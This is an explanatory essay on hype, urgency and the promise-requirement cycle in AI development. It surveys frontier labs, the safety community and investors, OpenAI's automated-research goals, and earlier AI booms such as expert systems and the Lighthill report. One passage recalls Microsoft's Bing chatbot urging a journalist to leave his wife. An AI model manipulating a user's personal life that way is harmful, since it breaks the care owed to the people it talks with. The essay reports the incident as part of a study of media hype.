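# Hype and urgency in AI development communities

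## What are hype and urgency, and which communities are meant?

Hype about a technology is collective excitement in which claims go beyond the evidence and draw in money, people and attention. Urgency is the shared sense that acting now matters far more than acting later, whether or not the facts support it. Both have been common in artificial intelligence (AI) since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Investors have put enormous sums into the field, companies are racing to release stronger models, and many of the people doing the work expect it to radically change ordinary life within years. Some of them also think it could go catastrophically wrong. People disagree about how this combination affects developers' caution. Part of the disagreement is about who exactly is excited, who is in a hurry, and how an outsider could find out.

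### Hype, urgency and accelerationism

Scholars have not settled on one definition of hype. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation, starts from the work of the communication scholar Powers. In 2012, Powers described hype as a state of anticipation that grows out of circulating promotion and ends in "a crisis of value". Bareis adds exaggeration to the definition, so that only an implausible promise counts as hype. *Will the bubble burst?* (Michalec, 2025) lists the elements of hype as promotion, exaggerated claims, collective frenzy, leadership and strong emotion, with effects on markets, politics and the media.

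Bareis's definition is hard to apply to AI because it requires deciding whether a promise is implausible, which is what people are arguing about. The definition at the top is looser for this reason. A claim can go beyond the evidence available at the time and still come true years later.

Bareis also thinks that "hypers", the people who start and steer a hype, do not much care whether what they say is true. He studied company web pages for six chatbots, public statements by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. These sources are good evidence of what people said in public but weak evidence of what they privately believed, and plenty of AI researchers seem to believe the large claims sincerely. The definition used here therefore does not include insincerity. Bareis's claim that nobody can hype alone is better supported, since an audience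 of users, journalists and investors has to take up the promise and spread it.

Hype and urgency often travel together. Bareis notes how often promoters invoke a closing window of opportunity, and a bleak future for anyone who misses it. In an interview that Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, published, the investigative journalist Marché Arends counts urgency itself among the stories the industry pushes. Muniesa (2026), in *Hype, Paranoia, and the Fascist Propensity in Tech*, adds that hype can consist of alarm and anxiety as much as thrill. The announcement of an educators' conference, listed as the Social Science Research Council's *5th Annual Civics of Technology Online Conference*, goes further and attributes hype to AI boosters and AI doomers alike. ("Doomer" is a dismissive label for someone who thinks AI may cause catastrophe and wants caution.)

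People who feel urgency about AI and people who hype it are not always the same people. A safety researcher who thinks human-level AI is two years away can feel desperately short of time and see the industry's promotion as part of the danger. A start-up founder can constantly promote AI as the next big wave after crypto without being worried about it. Alarm can also be hype, but only when it goes beyond the evidence, which has to be shown case by case.

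Accelerationism is the view that technology, in this case AI, should be developed as fast as possible. Its best-known form in AI is effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022. Accelerationism is a view about what should happen, so a person can hold it without exaggerating anything. Urgency can lead people to demand the opposite, a pause in development.

Much of the recent writing on these definitions comes from hype studies, a research programme that grew out of a 2024 conference on the social study of science and technology. Its first conference, held in Barcelona in September 2025, had more than 400 registered participants, according to Human-IST's *First Hype Studies Conference* (2025). *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, a founding position paper by Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and 19 colleagues, argues that hype is tied to funding, legitimacy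 and power, and tends to narrow the futures that people consider possible.

### Who the communities are

**Frontier labs** are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that these "labs" are businesses with profit motives and very rich partners. Before releasing a model, a frontier lab usually trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, then tests it for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, sometimes with outside help. Staff compare the results with the company's own written limits, add safeguards such as filters and monitoring, and decide who gets the model and when. A rival may get ahead during the weeks this takes.

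Jasmine Sun, a writer who documents the culture of Silicon Valley, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that because few people do this work, the personal convictions of a handful can have a lot of influence. One of her examples comes from a biography of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. The young company was running out of money when an investor, Luke Nosek, backed it because he believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, ought to be possible. Other venture capitalists thought he was crazy. The story gets told because the bet paid off, and biographies rarely cover similar convictions that led nowhere.

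People in and around the labs constantly discuss their **timelines**, which are their estimates of when AI will reach some level, such as doing all AI research. "Short" timelines usually mean a few years. The level matters as much as the date. In a clip that Hendrix played, for example, Elon Musk estimated that AI would be smarter than any single human within two years at most, and smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031.

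A looser scene of **start-ups and hacker houses**, shared homes where young founders and engineers live and work, surrounds the labs. The economics blogger Noah Smith described it from the inside in Noahpinion's *AI Techies!*, early in the ChatGPT boom, when people had just begun to call part of central San Francisco "Cerebral Valley". By his generous estimate, the whole subculture was a few thousand people. At parties that were also networking events, he met AI engineers, junior investors, amateur philosophers and founders from other parts of tech. One house tried to admit only AI researchers and founders who had already sold a company, but this failed because hardly anyone both qualified and wanted housemates.

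Smith also listed the beliefs that came with membership: the boom is just starting, AI will replace most jobs, AGI might turn malign, and making AI friendly to humans is crucial. He commented that these beliefs give the scene a sense of purpose and specialness whether or not they are true. That seems right, though a belief can flatter the people who hold it and still be true.

There is less hype and urgency in **academic machine learning** than at frontier AI companies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed researchers from both groups about the prospect of AI that automates AI research. Every interviewee at a frontier company had engaged with the idea and described regular discussion of it at work, which they said the company encouraged. The academics had often given it little thought, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers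 think about it at all. The academics described a sceptical culture, formed by decades of broken AI promises and by peer review that rewards criticism. The company researchers described huge commercial incentives and fast progress they had seen first-hand. It is hard to tell from these interviews which group has the more accurate view, because people inside the companies see more but also have more reason to believe that what they see is momentous.

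Universities and AI labs share people, who seem to move mostly from universities to labs. Transformer put the average computer science PhD stipend at about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, and training a frontier model in 2025 took over 100,000 specialised chips, which no university department has. Sun heard from a friend at Berkeley that about half of her PhD cohort had decided to graduate early for jobs at AI labs. This is a second-hand account of one cohort, but it is consistent with the differences in pay and computing resources.

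The **AI safety community** consists of researchers, non-profits and funders who work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, human extinction included. Transformer traces its main line of descent to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago, and much of its money to donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's own main funder, which makes the outlet's criticism of the community a bit more persuasive than it would otherwise be.)

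Urgency here has changed how people do research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, formerly of OpenAI, explained why someone who expects AGI within two years might not want to write papers at all. Much of the work therefore appears first on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where feedback comes quickly but mostly from people who already share the researchers' worries. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that members end up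 thinking alike.

**Investors** fund the scene. A venture capitalist told Smith that every deal reaching him was in generative AI. In Hendrix's interview, the sociologist Andreu Belsunces describes two kinds of speculation that reinforce each other: investors bet on future profits, while companies bet on future technology and need large promises to justify the money. The innovation scholar Harro van Lente uses the term "promise-requirement cycle" for the way a promise becomes an obligation.

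**Social media** connects these communities. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time a big paper reaches a conference, people have usually already seen it on Twitter. Safety groups have also begun to use social media to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from a gathering in Berkeley where creators who normally make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on warning their followers about rogue AI.

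These groups overlap so much that a person's opinions don't reliably show where they work. Sun says that many people whom others would call doomers work at frontier labs. He says the insult comes mainly from the venture-capital and start-up crowd, which sees AI as another industrial revolution of the kind that timid people would have stopped. The founder and several researchers of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, came from the labs. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier lab. Knowledge spreads quickly through these ties, and moods presumably do too.

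### Where the evidence comes from

Ideally, we would have long, independent observation of daily life inside a frontier lab, but such ethnography is rare because access is hard to get. Pollock and Williams (2026), in *After Hype*, studied a much less secretive trade, the industry analysts who rate new technology for corporate buyers, and even there most of the first requests to watch analysts at work were politely refused. The book's appendix, *Research Design and Methods*, describes how Pollock got in by going to a professional association's Christmas event and introducing himself to people whose job is managing relations with analysts. Over ten years, he did some 800 hours of observation and a large share of more than 140 interviews, won a seat on the association's board and began helping to organise its awards. His access was excellent, but such close involvement may have made it harder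 to stay detached.

Quicker ways into the AI world have their own drawbacks. Sun talked to lab researchers off the record, which probably made them franker but means nobody can check what they said. A review in American Affairs of an oral history by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called outsiders' written record of the AI industry poor and said that really understanding the industry requires being there in person. That may be true, but insiders chose who got that access.

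Journalists often learn more than academics about specific events, in many cases through unnamed sources. One former OpenAI employee, who feared professional retaliation, described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed research papers for unflattering implications. A reader can't tell how typical his experience was. Journalists also tend to favor extreme opinions because mild ones make dull headlines. Sun warns about this in her own reporting. She thinks much of the talk of a "permanent underclass", a feared future group with no economic leverage because they own no stake in AI, is an edgy joke, even though she has met young people who chose jobs because of it.

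Memoirs and resignation statements are signed, which helps, but their writers select themselves. Someone who leaves a company content, or stays there mildly uneasy, rarely publishes an essay about it. Surveys can in principle reach the majority who publish nothing, but busy researchers tend to ignore them, and those who reply may care about the topic more than those who don't. Experiments can change one condition and measure how behaviour changes, which the other sources cannot do. However, the setting is usually artificial, with volunteers playing for small stakes rather than executives with billions at risk.

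Company statements deserve attention because the companies know things that nobody else does, but the companies also have something to sell. The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a panel that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, as the company spends on hiring researchers. He may well be right, but he was also promoting his company's product. Companies' silence is not neutral either. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar than talk of its downsides.

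Nearly all of this evidence comes from the San Francisco Bay Area, with some from London, the safety community's other centre. Truex notes in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* that Sun has also collected observations in Washington and China, but this is unusual. Bareis's six chatbots included one from the French company Mistral and none from China, and his only newspaper was American. Researchers in Beijing or Paris work under different governments and investors, and most are outside the Bay Area's social scene, so claims about their hopes and sense of urgency need evidence gathered there.

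## How does a promise about AI become something people must deliver?

In the early 1990s, Harro van Lente came to doubt the usual picture of engineering, in which somebody notices a problem and then looks for a technology to solve it. He was following researchers who worked on membranes, which filter liquids and gases. At conferences and in interviews, they kept asking what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far the companies in California had got. Membranes looked promising, competitors were moving, and nobody wanted to miss the opportunity. One interviewee took van Lente's project as a sign that the field was important, since someone from a university was now writing its history.

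*Promising technology* (van Lente, 1993) concluded that promises turn into requirements. The thesis became a starting point for the sociology of expectations, the study of how statements about the future shape what people do in the present. In 2006, Mads Borup and three co-authors, including van Lente, wrote what is still a standard introduction to the field. They defined expectations as "real time representations of future technological situations and capabilities" (quoted in Alvial-Palavicino, 2015, *The Future as Practice*). An expectation is a picture of what a technology will do, and people already act on it when they apply for grants, choose jobs or decide what to build. Expectations are most powerful when a whole group shares them, because people eventually stop asking for reasons to believe them.

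### From promise to requirement

The promise-requirement cycle has roughly five steps:

1. Someone makes a general promise, for instance that AI will speed up science. It is vague enough that almost any later success would fit it.
2. Funders and rivals accept the promise. They don't have to be convinced. A rival only has to worry that others are convinced and will get there first.
3. Researchers, managers and funders translate the promise into specific requirements, such as a test score, a working prototype or a date. Somebody now has to deliver.
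4. The work gets a protected space, meaning money, staff and time that it could not yet earn by its results.
5. People compare the results with the requirements and adjust the promise. They may raise it, water it down or drop it, and new promises start the next round.

Promises also depend on larger promises. A claim about a new membrane material depended on the promise of membrane technology, which depended on a general belief in technological progress. Alvial-Palavicino calls the broad kind an "umbrella promise" and describes how work on specific promises makes it more believable. Failures do less damage than one might expect. Pesch (2019) notes in *Democracy versus innovation* that when a technology fails, its promoters blame too little money, too much legislation or a society that was not ready, and their own credibility often goes unexamined.

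The best-known success is Moore's law, the expectation that computing power keeps growing while its cost falls. Alvial-Palavicino attributes this success to an association of chipmakers and researchers that issued yearly forecasts and organised the industry around them. Each company could plan for the next step because it expected the others to do the same. The case shows that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts, though she calls it an extreme case. Coordination also can't be the whole explanation, since smaller transistors had to be physically possible.

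The cycle also changes how people judge caution. Once someone has set a date, a team that spends an extra month on testing is failing to deliver rather than just being slow. A safety check can survive this pressure if someone has made it a requirement too. This suggests that an AI company can weaken its own caution simply by announcing a deadline, though that is an inference, because Van Lente did not study AI labs.

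### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's plan to automate its own research has gone through most of the cycle in public. The general promise is older than the plan. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, dates the spread of the term AGI among companies and investors to 2018, when OpenAI declared that its mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity. Investors accepted the promise. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership in January 2023, and a group led by the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in April 2025, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up. Rivals seem to have accepted it too. In the interview study described earlier, every researcher from a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed automating AI research.

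In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two internal goals that turned a broad hope about AI and science into deadlines for staff: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and admitted that the company might totally fail.

The protected space is the hardest step to see from outside. Investors' money lets OpenAI pay for research that doesn't yet earn money, and Altman's remark about chips implies that the project gets a large share of the company's computing power. Only insiders know how large that share is and what other work was set aside for it.

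On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. By "intern" it meant a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. This doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need plenty of help too. But "intern" can describe a wide range of abilities, and OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and judged the result.

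In the textbook version of the cycle, a new promise follows success, but Altman had already announced both goals together. Meeting the first goal made the second more credible, and OpenAI repeated the March 2028 target for the second when it announced that it had met the first.

The verdict came six days into the target month. The deadline could have produced it, since a company that has named a date has a strong reason to conclude that it met it. But people who watch a technology improve from the inside can also forecast it well, and OpenAI may have predicted its models' progress correctly.

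### Who believes the promise most firmly

How sure people are of a technology seems to depend on how close they are to the work. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a **certainty trough**, a curve that plots people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from those who produce the knowledge about it. The people who build and test the system are fairly uncertain because they know about the shortcuts and failed runs. The most certain people are in the middle, committed to the programme and reliant on results they don't produce themselves. Uncertainty rises again further out, among opponents of the technology and supporters of a rival one.

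MacKenzie sketched his curve from interviews and documents rather than plotting measured data. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen later found a partial exception among climate modellers, some of whom trusted their own models more than scientists in neighbouring fields did.

In AI, the middle would include investors, executives, sales staff and many policy advisers. It is a plausible guess, not yet tested, that they are surer than the people who read the error logs. However, researchers at frontier companies seem to take the automation of their own work more seriously than academics do, although they are closer to it. This may be because they spend their days coding with their company's models as well as building them. Many also own shares in the company. A survey that put the same questions to researchers, managers and investors at the same labs could show whether the trough exists in AI.

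### How ChatGPT's promise spread

A promise gets accepted only if it reaches people far from the work. Bareis reconstructed how this happened with ChatGPT, using the web pages, public statements and newspaper articles mentioned earlier. He found the 17 technology figures he studied by following their references to one another. He picked the 86 articles by hand from more than 800 search results, many of which were duplicates or irrelevant. He then coded this material for metaphors, motifs and theatrical techniques, and sorted the results into four building blocks.

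He calls the first "strategic ignorance". Companies presented language models as if they were stores of knowledge. ChatGPT's landing page invited people to ask it anything, although the early version could not look up information and often made things up. "The weird and eerie" refers to the fascination with chatbots' uncanny behaviour, which peaked when the journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. "The battle" refers to how the press turned competition between technology giants into a spectacle. "Crossing the line of the normal" covers talk of AI as either an apocalypse or a quasi-religious calling.

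The battle is the block that matters most for the promise-requirement cycle, because it concerns rivals. Bareis found that the newspaper used the language of battle more than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes worried him. But journalists did not simply invent the competition. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher who was then at Google, explained that a for-profit company could not let Bing replace Google search. Fear for its search business was enough to force Google to deliver a chatbot of its own soon afterwards, whether or not it believed everything people said about chatbots.

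The study is less convincing on why ChatGPT in particular took off. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot, released in August 2022, flopped after giving wrong answers. Bareis points out that ChatGPT also gave wrong answers, and credits much of its success to an early launch, an inviting interface and the way OpenAI framed the product. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT was much more useful. Web pages and newspaper articles can't distinguish between these explanations, because a good product and a well-promoted one would both have produced a lot of excited coverage.

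### Promises that nobody can check yet

OpenAI's promise of a research intern had a date, so in September 2026 people could at least ask whether the company had delivered. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hardly anyone can check the larger promise of AGI in the present, because it rests on so many uncertainties. He calls this kind of long-running overpromising about a transformation of civilisation **deep hype**. It can keep attracting attention and investment for much longer than ordinary hype, which has to produce results before people lose interest.

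His paper, which he calls theoretical, draws on statements and documents by leading figures in AGI and sorts the uncertainties in them into nine areas. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. Vagueness is useful in all nine areas because investors, researchers and officials can each read their own hopes or fears into the promise. He also argues that promoters present AGI as near enough to require investment now but distant enough that nobody can hold them to the promise.

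One of his examples shows how such a vague promise can become a requirement. According to reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat AGI as achieved when it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. This is a strange definition of intelligence, but an accountant could check whether the profit target had been met.

Belsunces Gonçalves is right that people use the word AGI loosely and that vague terms are easy to sell. His claim that AGI's predicted arrival keeps getting pushed later is weaker, even judged by his own examples. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said it could come as early as 2026 or much later, and in 2025 Demis Hassabis spoke of 2030. Legg's date, by then 14 years old, was still in the middle of the range. In describing how alarm about AI spread in 2023, Belsunces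 Gonçalves also misplaces an open letter calling for a pause in AI training. He puts it six days after a US Senate hearing, but it came almost eight weeks before.

A bigger problem is that he treats uncertainty as a strategy promoters use. Some of them surely do use it that way. But nobody could have known in 2018, or even in 2022, exactly what advanced AI would do or when, so honest researchers would have sounded uncertain too. Showing that the vagueness was strategic would require evidence of what the promoters privately thought.

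Near-term promises and deep ones also support each other. A promise with a deadline can make one without a deadline more credible. When OpenAI says that its research intern works, AGI seems closer, although the intern's success is little evidence of how AGI would affect the economy or human survival.

### Warnings that repeat the promise

Critics can also strengthen a promise. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined **criti-hype** for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims and turns them into threats. One of his targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about how social media companies manipulate their users. Vinsel thought it exaggerated the companies' influence, as the companies themselves do when they talk to advertisers. Similarly, a promoter may say that AI will soon do everyone's job, and a critic may warn of mass unemployment, without either of them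 examining whether AI can do the work.

This takes attention that critics could give to problems that already exist. Bareis borrows the phrase "wishful worries" from the historian David Brock, who used it for problems that would be nice to have. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about disruption and AI have done so well in the media, where promises about new technologies circulate on a massive scale.

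Bareis makes a similar complaint about two open letters from 2023, one demanding a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and the other comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In his view, the letters drew attention to chatbots and away from misinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies. He also notes that some of the people stressing catastrophe were chief executives building the systems.

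However, his own account includes a case that doesn't fit this well. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the second letter, helped write a California bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety testing and legal liability on large AI developers. Big technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it. If warnings about catastrophe were mainly good advertising, the companies had little reason to fight a bill based on them. Perhaps they like general warnings but not specific obligations. That would fit the promise-requirement cycle, since a warning, like a promise, binds people only once it becomes a requirement.

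The word "criti-hype" is a useful reminder to check a promoter's claims before basing a criticism on them, but it doesn't show whether the claims are true. If a company says its model can find serious security holes in software, and it can, then a critic who repeats the claim as a warning is correct.

### The Gartner curve

The most familiar theory of hype is the hype cycle, which the consultancy Gartner has charted since 1995. In this cycle, expectations of a new technology shoot up after a trigger, reach a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb slowly to a plateau where the technology is productive. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine observe in *Comparing technological hype cycles* that consultancies offer such models to help clients decide when to invest.

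Many technologies have disappointed people after a burst of excitement, and AI has had several booms and slumps. But Gartner's curve also includes a recovery and a fixed order of stages. In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies since 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that had then moved even somewhat predictably along the curve. More than 50 appeared on the chart for only one year. His review wasn't a formal academic test, but a general law should have fit far more of the technologies.

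Hype cycles also vary in shape. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, attracted early excitement, then new money and new promises after research on it won the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics. Belsunces Gonçalves, drawing on van Lente's later work, adds that technologies with broad or vague uses survive disappointment more easily than narrowly defined ones, because their promoters can rebrand them or find another application. AI has a very broad range of uses, so even a severe disappointment in one might not produce a general trough.

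It is also unclear what the curve measures. Bareis, whose material ends in August 2024, thought the chatbot hype had probably already peaked, but OpenAI's record funding round came in April 2025. A single curve can't show that attention, investment and technical progress can peak years apart.

The chart still has influence. Pollock and Williams argue that analysts' charts and rankings affect when companies invest, what governments fund and which start-ups seem credible. They describe Juvo, a financial technology start-up that offered a digital identity to people poorly served by banks. Analysts took little notice until Juvo renamed its product "financial identity as a service", which fitted their categories. Juvo then won their endorsement and a partnership with Mastercard. In 2024, within months of the most extravagant claims about generative AI, analysts had divided it into subfields with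 separate adoption curves. Even if a chart is wrong about how technologies develop, it can create expectations that companies must meet. It can also make failure look normal, since a technology that disappoints everyone seems to have reached the trough the chart predicts.

### Can the theory predict anything?

The sociology of expectations yields some loose predictions that researchers can check. It predicts that after funders accept a promise, rivals will cite each other's efforts as reasons to hurry, managers will set milestones, and people who miss a milestone will blame a lack of resources. It can't predict which promises will win acceptance, how long the support will last, or whether the technology will work.

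Alvial-Palavicino acknowledges that, outside tightly coordinated cases like Moore's law, researchers can trace the effects of expectations only in hindsight, and that most expectations never come true. Jeroen Oomen and colleagues objected in 2022 that the theory does not fully explain why some expectations fulfil themselves while people revise or abandon others. The choice of cases makes this problem worse, because scholars mostly study technologies that became famous and rarely write about promises that nobody took up.

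The theory could explain almost any outcome of OpenAI's March 2028 goal. It can explain the company missing the date and blaming a shortage of chips, or announcing a triumph based on a narrow definition of "researcher". If OpenAI builds a system that plainly does a researcher's whole job, a sociologist can say that the promise attracted the money that made it possible. A fairer test would compare many goals of similar difficulty, some public and some private, to see whether the public goals got more staff and computing power, whether teams met them more often, and whether they cut testing to do it. AI companies probably have the records needed for this comparison, but they have little reason to share them.

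The cycle also looks much the same whether or not the promise is fulfilled. Van Lente and his successors set aside the question of whether a technology would work because they wanted to explain how people act before anyone knows. In the summer of 2026, an observer who followed only the investment, the deadline and the rivalry around OpenAI could not have told whether its models were about to become useful research assistants. To find out, outsiders would have had to choose the tasks, define success beforehand and count the failed runs.

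## How did earlier technology communities behave when they were in a hurry?

Nobody knows yet how OpenAI's March 2028 goal will turn out, but we do know how earlier rushes ended. AI researchers have gone through several booms, one of which collapsed soon after some of the field's leaders publicly worried about it. Engineers in other parts of computing gave up sleep, pay and marriages for machines that few people now remember. Most of the physicists who were building the atomic bomb to beat Germany kept working on it after Germany was defeated. Molecular biologists, by contrast, once postponed some of their most exciting experiments because they were unsure the work was safe.

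### AI's own booms

AI's first famous forecasts came from people who had just built something that worked. In a 1957 speech written with his colleague Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech at length.

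Simon and Newell had some grounds for their optimism. With the programmer Clifford Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs of theorems, and other people had computers playing decent checkers and designing small electric motors. Simon even warned his audience that such successes were still very few. But he wrongly expected the methods that had worked on the first problems to work soon on much harder ones. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than predicted.

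The way early AI was funded gave researchers a reason to keep promising success. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, explains in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that early AI needed very expensive computers, had few sponsors and produced little that anyone could sell. Labs therefore had to persuade government agencies that spectacular success was close. The most generous sponsor, the US military research agency ARPA, funded a few well-connected groups without competitive review or a commitment to deliver anything specific. In terms of van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, these groups had a protected space but hardly any requirements to meet.

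Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI as an outsider, and he spent two months on it. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he found respectable achievements in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about the work he labelled "Building Robots", which was meant to join these two fields into one general science of intelligence.

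Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the pieces grows so fast that extra computing power hardly helps. Success with coloured blocks on a table was therefore weak evidence of success in a kitchen. He also reported that in 1972 respected scientists were still writing to him about the possibility of all-purpose intelligence on a human scale in the 1980s.

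The Lighthill report was less independent than it looked. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), research by the historian Jon Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a strong steer about what it expected him to find. Haigh goes further and says the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from one controversial lab, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. If so, the failed predictions were not the only reason for the cuts, though they did make the field an easy target for a funder that already had doubts.

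The product of the next boom was the **expert system**, a program that imitates a specialist by applying rules. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialist, wrote down the rules, ran them on test cases and went back to ask about the mistakes. The best-known example, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into plans for building them. Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, reports DEC's boast that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

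The US was in a hurry because it feared falling behind Japan, which had launched a large advanced computing programme. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who also co-founded three AI companies, warned that the US would lose computing, as it had lost televisions and motorcycles, without massive public investment in expert systems. In 1983, DARPA (formerly ARPA) began its own large programme on the assumption that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved.

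By 1984, AI's main American conference was starting to feel like a trade show, and it included a panel on whether the excitement would end badly. *AI Magazine* published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which DARPA's self-driving vehicles would fail within five years, Japan would give up, every start-up would fold and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely but wanted colleagues to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

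The other panellists disagreed about the danger. Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled a colleague telling him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years, and now admitted that he hadn't. He feared that large companies would put barely trained staff on AI, get poor results and complain to the government. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out but thought enough projects would succeed to keep the money coming. John McDermott, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon AI, since people often settle for less than they hoped for.

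Much of the worst case came true. DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace experts found they had to hire new experts to maintain the systems, and by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff for this. But the optimists weren't foolish. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as a disputed idea, moved from labs into start-ups and attracted bold claims, but went on to become a huge industry.

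Schank's own behaviour suggests why the warning achieved so little. He told the audience that he "got scared and started a company at the same time". A researcher who promised less would probably have lost money and students to someone who promised more, and nobody on the panel could change that. Vassilis Galanos found the same tension decades later when he interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023). They worried that hype could harm their research, but many also admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funding.

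### Was there an AI winter?

People often describe AI's history as a series of summers and winters, with a first winter from 1974 to 1980 and a second starting in the late 1980s. Haigh argues that the first one never happened. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, during the supposed winter. Some elite labs did lose money, but Haigh points to a 1973 law, inspired by Vietnam-era concerns about military power over universities, that barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use. It is unclear how much Lighthill's report influenced American funders, if at all.

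Society membership is a weak measure of a field's health, since joining costs much less than running a lab. Still, the membership figures make it hard to believe that researchers in general abandoned AI in the 1970s. Haigh accepts that the later AI winter was real, at least in the US and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose during the same years.

Galanos objects to the metaphor of AI "winters". AI is a bundle of techniques, some of which kept improving while investors had lost interest, and hype tends to move between social groups rather than simply fade. The metaphor also suggests that another winter must follow, as it does in nature. Past busts are a reason to ask whether today's products are worth their cost, but they don't show that AI must crash again.

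### Signing up, and taking the company's risk

The classic account of why people on a salary work nights and weekends is Tracy Kidder's *The Soul of a New Machine* (1981), about engineers at Data General, a Massachusetts company that was losing ground to DEC. *The Immortal Soul of an Old Machine*, Haigh's essay on the book in Communications of the ACM, describes how the team's leader, Tom West, won approval for a new computer by promising to finish it in one year, which was impossible. He then staffed the project with young men just out of engineering school. His lieutenants told them that the group took only the best and that the hours would be long.

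The recruits then "signed up", which meant agreeing to do whatever the machine needed, including a lot of unpaid overtime. Kirkus Reviews noted when the book came out that this commitment often went unspoken. The arrangement worked because people feel more bound by an unreasonable promise they have made freely than by one a manager imposes. The work was also enjoyable. One engineer said 98% of the thrill came from knowing that the thing he had designed worked.

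The team had prototype hardware in six months. The finished computer took longer than promised, but it sold well and sustained Data General for years. A prize-winning book was written about this team, not about the company's better-resourced team in North Carolina, whose project to build a more ambitious machine failed.

Gideon Kunda studied the same kind of commitment across a whole company in *Engineering Culture* (1992), an ethnography of a high-tech corporation he called Tech. The company presented itself as informal and flexible, with engineers who managed themselves. Kunda argued that this image hid **normative control**, in which a company shapes what employees believe and feel so that they push themselves and managers rarely need to give orders. Tech used presentations, rituals and company writings to teach employees what a committed member was like.

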